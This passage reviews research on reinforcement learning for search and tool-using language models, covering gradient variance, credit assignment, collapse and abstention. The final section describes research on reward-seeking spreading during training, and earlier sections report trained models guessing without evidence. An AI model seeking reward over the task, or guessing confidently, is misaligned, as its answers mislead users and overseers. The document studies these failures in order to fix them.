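The derivation assumes a bounded reward, a baseline that does not depend on the sampled rollout, and rollouts from the current policy. It does not assume that the steps are independent. GRPO departs from it slightly because dividing by the standard deviation can produce weights above 1. In a group of eight with one success, that success has an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$, the largest possible value. This makes the bound on a rollout's contribution seven times as large, but still linear in the horizon.

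This is an upper limit, and the true variance can be much smaller. If every rollout succeeds and the baseline is 1, the variance is zero at any horizon. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models for multi-turn conversations, gives a condition under which the variance does grow. It approximates the variance as a sum of one contribution per turn, which grows in proportion to the number of turns as long as the average contribution does not shrink towards zero. This approximation treats the contributions of different turns as uncorrelated, which is a stronger assumption than the upper limit needs and may fail when all the contributions contain the same final score.

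More variance does not always worsen the signal-to-noise ratio, because the true gradient can grow too. The effect depends heavily on the task, as two artificial examples show. In both, the model chooses between two tool calls at each step, currently with equal probability, and the baseline is 0.5.

In one task with $H$ steps, only the first choice affects the answer, and each step has its own parameter (the log-odds of the better call). Every rollout pushes the first parameter by +¼, in the correct direction, and pushes each of the other $H-1$ parameters by +¼ or −¼ at random. The squared signal is 1/16 and the variance is $(H-1)/16$ per rollout, so the ratio of squared signal to variance after averaging $N$ rollouts is $N/(H-1)$. Reaching a ratio of 1 takes 4 rollouts with five steps, 19 with twenty and 49 with fifty.

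In the other task, a single parameter controls all the choices, as when a model uses the same skill at every step. The answer is right if more than half of the choices are right. The squared signal and the variance both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so for long rollouts their ratio stays at about 1.75 per rollout however many steps the trainer adds.

Doubling the number of steps therefore does not always require doubling the number of rollouts. When all rollouts have the same length, dividing the gradient by the number of steps or tokens does not help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor.

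GRPO's baseline adds more noise because it is the same group mean at every step, although the chance of success changes during a rollout. Suppose a model answers the bridge question correctly in 25% of all attempts, but in 80% of those in which it has found both opening years. After it finds them, the outcome still has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which would be the average squared weight if the baseline were 0.80. With the group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, the average squared weight is 0.16 + (0.80 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.46, nearly three times as much.

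Wang and colleagues sum such mismatches over the whole rollout. The total can grow with the number of turns, but so can the variance that would remain with a perfect baseline. The group mean's disadvantage relative to that variance may therefore grow, stay constant or shrink in longer rollouts.

### Successes become rare when every step must be right

Some tasks fail if any step is wrong. If each of $h$ steps has a 90% chance of being right when all earlier steps were right, the whole chain succeeds with probability $0.9^h$, which is 59% for five steps, 12% for twenty and 0.5% for fifty. Motwani and colleagues calculate how this affects the gradient.

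Consider step $k$ in such a chain. Let $s$ be the probability that all earlier steps are right, $q$ the probability that step $k$ is then right, and $T$ the probability that all later steps are right after that. The success rate of the chain is $s_h = sqT$, which also serves as the baseline. The calculation gives each step its own parameters, and only rollouts with a correct start say anything about those of step $k$. Such a rollout can end in three ways:

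| What happens from step $k$ on | Probability | Score minus baseline | Gradient term of step $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step $k$ is wrong | $1-q$ | $-s_h$ | $-\nabla q/(1-q)$ |
| Step $k$ is right, a later step is wrong | $q(1-T)$ | $-s_h$ | $\nabla q/q$ |
| All steps are right | $qT$ | $1-s_h$ | $\nabla q/q$ |

Multiplying across each row, adding the rows and multiplying by $s$ gives the average gradient, $sT\,\nabla q$. The same sum with squared entries gives the average squared length:

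$$s\,\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2 \left[\frac{T(1-s_h)^2 + (1-T)s_h^2}{q} + \frac{s_h^2}{1-q}\right].$$

Subtracting the squared average, $s^2T^2\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2$, leaves the variance of a single rollout. Dividing the squared average by this variance and multiplying by $N$ gives the exact ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N\,sTq(1-q)}{(1-q) + sqT\,\big(sq - 3(1-q)\big)}.$$

The factor $\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2$ cancels, so the ratio depends only on the probabilities. Setting it to 1 and solving for the batch size gives a simpler expression:

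$$N = \frac{1}{s_h} + \frac{sq}{1-q} - 3.$$

The first term is the average number of rollouts per success. For the first step of a chain, $s = 1$. With $q = 0.9$, the second term is 9 and the batch size is $1/s_h + 6$. The next table shows how many rollouts give a ratio of 1 at the first step, at three levels of reliability per step.

| Steps | 0.7 per step | 0.9 per step | 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
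| 1 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 97.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 97.1 |
| 20 | about 1,250 | 14.2 | 97.2 |
| 50 | about 56 million | 200 | 97.7 |

When each step has a 0.9 chance of success, a chain of five steps needs only slightly more rollouts than a single step, and a chain of twenty needs twice as many as a single step. Beyond that, the number depends mainly on how rarely the whole chain succeeds, and a chain of 100 steps needs about 37,700 rollouts. When the chance is 0.99, length has almost no effect over this range. The trainer needs about 97 rollouts even for short chains, because the first step fails only once in a hundred attempts, which leaves few failures to compare with its successes.

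Rare success affects every step in the chain. In the chain of fifty steps at 0.9, the last step needs about 191 rollouts, nearly as many as the first. The average gradient also shrinks. For the first step it is $T\,\nabla q$, and with 49 further steps $T$ is about 0.006. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges these updates and their noise by the same factor. About 96% of groups of eight rollouts would contain only failures.

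A real model uses the same parameters at every step, so training on one step can improve the others. Motwani and colleagues estimate that sharing parameters multiplies the ratio by a factor proportional to the horizon. As the horizon grows, an exponential decline soon outweighs this gain.

Their measurements suggest that successes can become rare even faster than the formula predicts. They tested a three-billion-parameter model, without tools, on chains of school mathematics questions in which each answer supplies a number for the next question.

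| Questions in the chain | Accuracy if errors were independent | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% |

On chains of five questions, the model needed about 28 attempts per success instead of the expected 2.6. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that only long chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Part of the gap may also come from inserting earlier answers into later questions, which can produce awkward numbers that the original questions did not contain.

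Training directly on chains of five questions did not improve accuracy on such chains, which fell from 3.57% to 1.49%. Training on short chains first and lengthening them in stages raised it to 9.82%. These percentages match 12, 5 and 33 correct answers out of 336, so the fall could be due to chance, but the gain from staged training is clear. The trainer sampled 16 attempts per question. At a success rate of 3.57%, all 16 would fail for at least 56% of questions.

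Mistakes in tool use are often easier to recover from than mistakes in these chains. A model that sends a poor query can read the results and try again, so one bad step doesn't necessarily ruin the rollout. If the model notices every failed step and retries it once, a success rate of 90% per attempt becomes 99% per step, and a task with twenty necessary steps succeeds 82% of the time instead of 12%. The formula fits best when the model can't undo a mistake or doesn't notice it, for example when it misreads 1937 as 1933 and uses the wrong year in every later step.

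### Later steps can blur the effect of an early one

An early step can be hard to judge even when successes are common. Suppose a model is either on track or off track after each step, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it to the other state. The model gives the right answer if it ends on track. A good first step improves the chance of success, but later mistakes may undo its effect, and later corrections may make up for a bad one.

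Each further step multiplies the gap in success rate between a good and a bad start by 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9. The gap is 90 percentage points after one further step, 35 after ten, 12 after twenty and 0.5 after fifty. The overall success rate stays near 50%, so the log would contain many successes and failures, but almost none of the difference between them would come from the first step.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) turns this observation into a general limit. It groups the possible histories into a smaller set of states, such as "on track" and "off track", that contain everything relevant to the rest of the rollout. It then compares two hypotheses about step $t$, for example that the step was sound or that it contained an error. The two hypotheses lead to different probabilities for the state after step $t$, but all later steps work the same way under both.

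The chi-squared divergence measures how easily samples can distinguish the two hypotheses. For a right-or-wrong result with success probabilities $p_0$ and $p_1$, it is $(p_0-p_1)^2/\big(p_1(1-p_1)\big)$. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the state probabilities right after step $t$. The contraction coefficient $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the divergence that can survive one further step. In the example with 5% switches, $\eta = 0.9^2 = 0.81$.

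After $H-t$ further steps, at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of the divergence is left, and reducing the final state to "right" or "wrong" cannot increase it. This is the signal decay bound. Distinguishing two distributions with a small divergence takes a number of samples of the order of one divided by the divergence. Emadi derives

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent outcomes and $\epsilon$ is the combined probability of a false alarm and a missed error. Solving for the distance to the end of the rollout gives the critical horizon:

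$$H - t \le \frac{\ln\!\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, the limit is about $\ln(100{,}000)/\ln(1/0.9)$, or roughly 110 steps. At $\eta = 0.7$ it falls to 32. Doubling the number of rollouts adds only 6.6 steps in the first case, so extra data extends the limit slowly. The formula gives only a necessary condition, so a step 100 steps from the end might still be impossible to judge in a particular task. However, Emadi also constructs cases in which the required number of samples grows at exactly the rate the formula implies.

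The chains in which every step must be right satisfy the same inequality, with $\eta$ at most the success probability of a step. But the two problems look different in practice. When successes are rare, most groups contain only failures. When later steps obscure the effect of an early one, the success rate can be reasonable and most groups can contain both successes and failures, yet the gradient for early steps still changes direction from batch to batch.

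We don't yet know how strongly the steps of real tool-using models blur earlier ones. Emadi tested the decay formula on artificial chains with ten states and a known contraction coefficient $\eta$, chosen so that the bound holds with equality. The measured values matched the predictions exactly, which confirms the algebra but doesn't give the value of $\eta$ for a search agent. One could estimate that value by sampling many continuations from different points of a rollout and measuring how much their results overlap.

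A faded signal can also mean that the early step matters little under the current policy. In the example with 5% switches, a bad first step lowers the final success rate by only half a percentage point after fifty further steps. The true gradient for that step is therefore small, and failing to improve the step loses at most half a point for now. The step may matter more as the model improves. If the later steps switch only 1% of the time, the same bad start lowers the final success rate by 36 points.

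In the chain of fifty steps that must all be right, a wrong first step lowers the success rate by a similarly small amount, about 0.6 points, but this brings it to zero. A small effect on the success rate is therefore not enough to judge whether a step deserves attention. It also matters whether the model can still succeed after getting that step wrong.

A check during the rollout reduces the number of steps between an action and the test that gives it credit. If the trainer tests whether the model is on track 25 steps after the first step, the gap for that first step is 7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 at the end. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks best protect the hardest step when every step blurs the signal equally.

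### What parallel rollouts can and cannot add

Sampling more rollouts from the same starting point seems an obvious way to recover a weak signal, and GRPO already does so. If $W$ outcomes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W}\big(1 + (W-1)\rho\big).$$

The group is therefore equivalent to only $W_{\text{eff}} = W/\big(1+(W-1)\rho\big)$ independent rollouts, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.2, ten rollouts are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones and a hundred to 4.8, with an upper limit of 5. In the formula for the critical horizon, $n$ becomes the number of starting points multiplied by $W_{\text{eff}}$. With $\eta = 0.9$ and a correlation of 0.2, even unlimited parallel sampling extends the horizon by only 15 steps.

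Emadi tested the formula on a language model by sampling 1, 4 and 16 answers per question for a set of school mathematics questions from GSM8K. Answers to the same question had an average correlation of about 0.49. Sixteen answers reduced the variance only as much as 2.2 independent answers would have, close to the theoretical ceiling of 2.0.

Answers to the same question are correlated across a set of questions whenever some questions are easier than others. Suppose a model solves half of the questions 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. Even if it samples every answer independently, two answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.35²/0.25 = 0.49 across the set, which is the measured value. For any single question, the answers are still independent, and sixteen of them estimate its success rate as well as sixteen independent samples should. The measured correlation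 is therefore not evidence of a limit on what can be learned about a question from its own group of answers.

The limit does apply to estimates of average performance over many questions. One answer to each of 1,600 questions gives far more information about that average than 16 answers to each of 100 questions. GRPO needs several rollouts per question because it compares them with one another. Larger groups keep improving that comparison, but they don't measure how the model would do on questions outside the batch.

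Rollouts that share their early steps also cannot show how a different early step would have changed the success rate. If a model has already taken 1933 for the opening year of the Golden Gate Bridge, a hundred continuations from that point show how often it recovers, but not how often it would have succeeded after reading 1937, because none of them contains that alternative.

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes improbable outputs more likely, can help a group to contain different attempts. But Emadi points out that it also makes the later steps more random, which can blur the effect of the early ones faster. The proof covers only the extremes of fully random and fully deterministic behaviour, so it does not identify the best temperature in between.

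### Why one theorem finds outcome rewards nearly as good as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to factors polynomial in the horizon, provided that the data cover the relevant situations well enough. This result seems to contradict an exponential limit.

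The learner has a fixed set of $n$ rollouts from an old policy. Each rollout records every state, every action and the total reward, but no step rewards. The learner searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of functions that assign a reward to each state-action pair, and picks the function whose sums over each rollout best match the observed totals. Any method that needs process rewards can then use these fitted step rewards.

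Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a new policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average that the fitted rewards predict. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error satisfies

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor and $\mathcal{R}$ must contain the true reward function. For a fixed error, the number of rollouts grows with $H^3$. That is far better than exponential growth but not necessarily cheap, since the factor for fifty steps is 125,000 times the factor for one. As an upper bound, it may greatly overstate what a particular task needs.

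The coverage condition is expressed by the state-action coverage coefficient, $C_{\text{sa}}$. For each combination of step, state and action, the coefficient compares how often the new policy reaches it with how often the old one did, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios. A stricter coefficient compares the probabilities of complete rollouts. Suppose a model chooses between two search engines at each of twenty steps. Its old policy chose at random, and its new policy always uses engine A. If the state contains only the step number, the old policy used engine A half as often as the new one at every step, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The old policy chose engine A at all twenty steps in only one of every $2^{20}$ rollouts, so the coefficient for complete rollouts is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

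The weaker condition is enough because different rollouts pass through the same states. Many attempts at the bridge question might reach the state "has 1883, still needs the other year" by different routes and then continue differently. If the fitted rewards were badly wrong for some routes, the errors might cancel in one rollout but could not cancel in every combination of a route and a continuation. This argument requires the Markov property, which means the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

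For a language model, the state is often the complete text so far. The text before the last action identifies the whole rollout, and Jia and colleagues note that the two coefficients become essentially the same. In the example with two engines, $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to about a million because the text includes every earlier choice. The theorem still holds, but the bound it guarantees grows exponentially with the horizon.

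Emadi also explains the disagreement by coverage, arguing that it deteriorates exponentially in long processes where each step may fail. This holds when every step must be right. A policy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes fifty correct steps in 0.5% of its rollouts, while a perfect policy always does, so the coverage coefficient is at least 194. Coverage does not explain the example with 5% switches, where the model is often on track and often off track at every step. In that example, coverage stays bounded at any horizon as long as the old policy regularly tried each action.

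That example satisfies the coverage condition, yet the signal decay bound is exponential because it applies to a learner that uses only the final outcomes. Emadi's definition of outcome supervision gives the learner more information, since it sees every intermediate state and lacks only the labels for the steps. Emadi argues that the final outcome is still the only evidence about whether a step was correct. But a learner that sees the states can also observe how they follow one another, which is evidence the bound leaves out.

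A learner that sees only outcomes would need tens of thousands of rollouts to detect a gap of half a percentage point after fifty steps. One that can also recognise "on track" and "off track" needs far fewer. With 200 rollouts, it can estimate how often each step switches the state, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points around the true 5%. It can learn from the final scores that ending on track means success, then multiply the estimated effects of the fifty steps. The result gives the correct direction of the first step's effect almost every time, and the size of the gap to within about a quarter of its true value.

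The signal decay bound therefore does not hold for every learner that trains on final answers. It does describe plain GRPO well, because GRPO computes a step's advantage from final rewards alone and does not use the fact that two rollouts have reached equivalent states. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that any practical advantage of process rewards probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

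For policy gradients, that advantage can be large. Motwani and colleagues also derive the ratio for a process reward that gives 1 after every step up to the first mistake. In a fifty-step chain where each step is correct with probability 0.9, their formula implies that the first step needs about 8 rollouts to reach a ratio of 1, compared with 200 under the outcome reward. The last step still needs about 191, because few rollouts reach it without a mistake. Process rewards therefore help the early steps first, and the later steps become easier to learn as the early ones improve.

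Using intermediate states can also introduce errors. Two search rollouts almost never contain the same text, so the learner needs a summary that treats different texts as equivalent, and the summary may omit something important. The log may not contain the relevant information at all, as in Zhang's example of a hidden condition that determines the choice of tool. Emadi calculates that if a summary misstates the probabilities of the next state by up to 0.001 at each step, the predicted success rate can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points after fifty steps. That is ten times the half-point effect of the first step in the example with 5% switches, so a learner could replace a noisy estimate with a stable one that has the wrong sign.

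## What goes wrong when only the final answer is rewarded

Sampling more rollouts reduces noise, but it doesn't help when the average gradient reinforces bad habits. The first such habit is easy to miss because accuracy keeps rising while it develops.

### Correct answers without evidence

Liu and colleagues compared a three-billion-parameter model before and after training with the Search-R1 recipe. Its accuracy rose on all seven question sets. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 12% to 28%. But the share of its correct Bamboogle answers that appeared in the retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. After training, the model retrieved text containing the answer for only 19.2% of the questions, down from 35.2%, and answered more of them from memory.

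Bamboogle is the extreme case. The share also fell on MuSiQue, from 88.3% to 71.8%, but not on the other five sets. The average over all seven rose from 75.0% to 76.9%. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so accuracies of 12% and 28% correspond to 15 and 35 correct answers.

The drift is possible because GRPO credits a search only through the answers that accompany it. Take a group of $n$ rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the fraction that found the evidence, $c_1$ the success rate among those rollouts and $c_0$ the success rate among the rest. The grounding gap is $\Delta = c_1 - c_0$. The advantages of the evidence-finding rollouts add up to $np\,(c_1-\mu)/\sigma$. Since $\mu = p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0$, the difference $c_1 - \mu$ equals $(1-p)\Delta$, and the total is

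$$\frac{n\,p\,(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\Delta.$$

With eight rollouts, four of which found the evidence, $np(1-p)$ is 2. The total then depends on how often the two halves of the group succeed:

| Correct with evidence | Correct without evidence | $\Delta$ | $\sigma$ | Total advantage of the evidence-finding rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | +0.50 | 0.50 | +2.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
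| 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.25 | 0.48 | −1.03 |

Between the first row and the second, only the model's recall improves, yet the credit for finding evidence disappears. In the third row, the model also misuses the evidence more often, and GRPO discourages the rollouts that found it. The formula adds up one weight per rollout, but the actual gradient also depends on how each token's probability responds to the model's parameters, so the total indicates a tendency, not the exact change in behaviour.

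Accuracy can't reveal this drift, so a trainer needs a separate test. *Search-G1* removes the retrieved passages from a rollout just before the final answer and checks whether the answer changes. An unchanged answer suggests recall, unless the model had already copied the fact into its reasoning. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check whether the reasoning or the answer depended on the retrieved text, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The judge found no such dependence in 16.0% of cases for a model trained with Search-R1. The rate fell to about 4% when they displayed recalled and retrieved information separately and rewarded answers that matched the source the model had named.

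*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) measured which skills produce the gain in accuracy. It had a trained search model and its untrained starting version write a single rollout together, dividing four roles between them: reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and extracting the answer. It tested all 16 divisions to estimate how much each role contributed to the gain. Training had raised accuracy by up to 32 points, but better queries never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to search well.

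### A small correction for each part of the rollout

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, Grounded Credit Assignment, keeps the reward and slightly adjusts each token's advantage. It divides the model's output into the searches up to the first reply containing the answer, any later searches, and the final answer. A token in a rollout with advantage $A$ then receives

$$A + 0.2\,|A|\,k\,c.$$

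The coefficient $k$ depends on the part of the rollout:

- A search that leads to the evidence gets +0.5, even if the rollout fails.
- A final answer gets +1 if it uses the evidence correctly and −1 if it is wrong despite the evidence.
- Later searches get −0.1 or −0.2. During 900 updates of ordinary Search-R1 training, such searches had grown from 27% to 33% of the tokens in successful rollouts that found evidence.
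- A correct answer without evidence gets −0.1 if the document collection contained the answer.

The factor $c$ lies between 0 and 0.5. It makes positive corrections larger on tokens the model was unsure about, and negative corrections larger on tokens it wrote confidently. The correction is therefore at most 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 10% of the advantage, so it never changes the advantage's sign.

In the first group of the table, the rollout that found the evidence but failed has an advantage of −1. The correction can raise the advantage of its useful searches to −0.95 and lower that of its wrong answer to −1.10. A correct answer from memory still gets at least 0.99 instead of 1. In the second group, the total advantage of the evidence-finding searches is zero under GRPO, and the correction adds up to 0.17. In the third, their total rises from −1.03 to −0.83 at best. The correction can therefore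 determine whether the total is positive or negative when the grounding gap is close to zero, but it can't make the total positive in a group that clearly does better without those searches.

Small as it is, the correction had a large effect on the averages over the seven question sets:

| Model | Measure | Search-R1 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Accuracy | 37.4% | 43.1% |
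| 3 billion parameters | Evidence-supported share | 76.9% | 93.4% |
| 30 billion parameters | Accuracy | 46.3% | 52.6% |
| 30 billion parameters | Evidence-supported share | 92.3% | 94.1% |

The smaller model improved mainly because it found evidence for 64.7% of questions instead of 45.8%. Once it had evidence, it answered correctly about 66% of the time with either method. On Bamboogle, its evidence-supported share rose from 42.9% to 96.0%. The method needs careful scaling. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 10% to 15% by enlarging the coefficients, the small model's accuracy fell to 36.9%, slightly below that of plain Search-R1. A version with much larger corrections collapsed within 145 updates.

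Whether a passage contains the answer string is only a proxy for whether it supports the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this string match on the annotated supporting documents for 90,447 questions, and it missed the answer in 3.6% of cases, almost all of them yes-or-no questions. The test didn't cover irrelevant passages that happen to mention the answer. The correction also trains the model on the same string match later used to measure its evidence-supported share, so part of the rise to 93.4% may only show that the model learned to satisfy the match. The gain in accuracy is more independent evidence that the correction works, but it comes from two models of one family searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The method also needs the correct answer to every training question.

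### Punishing good calls in failed rollouts

GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the rollouts in a group, but not over their tool calls. Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed with two calls each, and two fail after five calls each. The successes have an advantage of +0.58 and the failures −1.73. Each call receives its rollout's advantage, so the twelve calls in the successes receive +6.9 in total and the ten calls in the failures receive −17.3. The total over all calls is negative even though three quarters of the rollouts succeeded, and the penalized calls include some that worked before the model made a later mistake.

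*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses this imbalance for MT-GRPO, a variant that counts a rollout's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation. Under MT-GRPO, the total credit for tool-call tokens is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more such tokens per turn than successful ones. In the example, MT-GRPO reduces the imbalance from −10.4 to −2.4.

Two other effects make the imbalance worse. Many trainers average the loss over all tokens in a batch, which gives long rollouts more weight, and failed rollouts are often long. In one analysis, this weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of the batches. Models also tend to try again after a failed call, and retries are more common in rollouts that end in a wrong answer. Training then penalizes even sensible retries because the final answer was wrong.

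In the paper's experiments, a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve mathematics problems by running code. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It kept calling the tool about as often, but fewer of its calls executed successfully. Under ReTool, another method that trains on final answers, a smaller model increasingly answered without tools even as its training accuracy rose. A trainer can detect either problem by tracking the share of calls that execute successfully and the number of calls in successful and failed rollouts separately.

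The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, has three parts. First, it raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens for a question by the same amount until their average is no longer negative. In the example of eight rollouts, it adds 0.47, so calls in successful rollouts get +1.05 and calls in failed ones get −1.26. Second, it adjusts the credit given to the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer, based on the average rewards of rollouts with and without tools. Third, it stores tool calls from correct rollouts and keeps training the model to imitate them.

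Compared with MT-GRPO, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.9% to 43.5% for one with three billion. Removing any one part of the method lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about three points. This supports the diagnosis but also shows that the shift in advantages explains only some of the gain. The shift removes negative average credit even on questions where the tool does harm, but the comparison with direct answers can still steer the model away from the tool.

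### Collapse and repetition

Training can also destroy the format of tool calls. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a user's requests require several tools over several turns. A model received positive feedback only if it completed the whole interaction.

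The failure developed in stages. At first the models produced valid tool calls and normal replies. Then fragments of the markers that delimit tool calls began to appear inside ordinary sentences. In the end, the 1.5-billion-parameter model opened a tool call and immediately ended its turn. Its reward dropped suddenly, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from the reference model, jumped and stayed high. The stray markers appeared before the complete collapse, so a trainer can catch the failure early by counting malformed outputs.

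The model kept some of its ability to use tools. On a second benchmark, the collapsed model scored 0% when the prompt used the training format, but 24.8% when the prompt used an unfamiliar format, close to the 26.0% it had scored before training. Most of that score came from simple calls, since the model failed every multi-turn task in the unfamiliar format both before and after training. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had made a few control markers too probable in one format, because nothing in the training protected the structure of the calls.

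They then tried several kinds of extra supervision. The table gives average scores on BFCL-V3.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct examples, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with correct solutions in place of some rollouts | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO with hints while sampling | 0% | 0.8% |
| GRPO alternating with fine-tuning on solutions to failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
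| The same, with written reflections on the model's steps | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Only the two alternating methods worked for both models. Substituting correct solutions directly into the GRPO groups probably failed because the model had not sampled them itself, which breaks an assumption of the policy gradient. Hints have a similar problem, because the trainer removes them before the update and so trains on outputs the model would rarely have produced without them. The alternating methods also lowered the smaller model's score in the unfamiliar format, from 26.0% to 8.8% without reflections and to 12.0% with them, so the extra examples made its skills more dependent on one way of writing calls. Both models are small and had low starting scores, and larger ones may be more stable.

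Training can also collapse while the output stays readable. *RAGEN* (2025) trained models in simple interactive environments, including Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and a bandit task, in which the model chooses between options with uncertain rewards. Performance improved early and then collapsed. Early in training on the bandit task, the model reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply and what reward each might give. Later, it wrote nearly the same text every time. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the Echo Trap and attributes it to training that reinforces a few reasoning templates until the model stops exploring. Using a critic sometimes delayed the instability but didn't prevent the reasoning from deteriorating.

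Repetition also removes the training signal, because nearly identical rollouts tend to get the same reward and GRPO depends on reward differences within a group. In Liu and colleagues' Search-R1 run, about 75% of groups had no variation in reward by the end of training. Some of these groups came from questions the model had mastered, so a trainer should also check how similar the rollouts are.

### Guessing when the evidence is missing

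When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a model gains nothing by saying that it doesn't know. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *ECHOSPEC*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence they had removed, allowing it to abstain. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 updates, that rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

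The original 47% didn't reflect good judgement either. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available. Training therefore mostly removed general caution rather than a well-developed ability to recognise missing evidence, but it still left a model that almost always guessed.

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If a wrong answer scores $-\lambda$ and an abstention scores 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)\lambda$ on average. Answering is then worthwhile only if

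$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 makes the threshold one half, and a penalty of ¼ makes it one fifth. The usual reward has no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

Plain GRPO undermines this remedy because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight rollouts abstain and the other six are wrong, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. Yang and colleagues found that with a penalty of only 0.1, plain GRPO drove abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 updates. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserved the effect of the penalty.

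The same reward encourages a model to stop at the first passage that states an answer. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the document collection, a released Search-R1 model switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had answered correctly. Its average number of searches fell from 2.49 to 1.89, although the correct evidence was still available. The untrained model was only four to five points less vulnerable, so most of the weakness was there before training on final answers made it worse.

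### Why habits spread with success

All these failures involve behaviour that the reward doesn't mention. A short calculation shows how such behaviour can still spread. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor $w$ that averages 1, and let $v$ be 1 for rollouts with some trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's frequency then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}[wv] - \mathbb{E}[v] = \text{Cov}(w, v).$$

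This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if it is more common among the rollouts that the update favours, whether or not it helped them succeed. Suppose half of all rollouts contain an unnecessary final search, and 60% of those succeed compared with 40% of the others, perhaps because the model tends to double-check answers it already has right. Then 60% of the successes contain the extra search, and a model that imitated them perfectly would make it 60% of the time instead of 50%. The grounding-gap formula uses the same covariance, with finding the evidence as the trait.

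*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation by using GRPO to train a small artificial policy whose probabilities can all be computed exactly. The reward was the same in every run and did not depend on the trait. Even so, traits positively correlated with reward became more common and negatively correlated traits became rarer, and these changes closely matched the equation. A trait that never appears has no covariance with reward, so this process can't create it. The equation still needs testing in language models, where outputs share parameters and an update for one also changes the probabilities of others.

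Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this kind of analysis into a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team verified it empirically on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Rollouts from every environment can reinforce reward-seeking, while a trick that works in one environment is reinforced only by rollouts there. The toy model makes the argument precise but can't show how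 strong the effect is in large language models.

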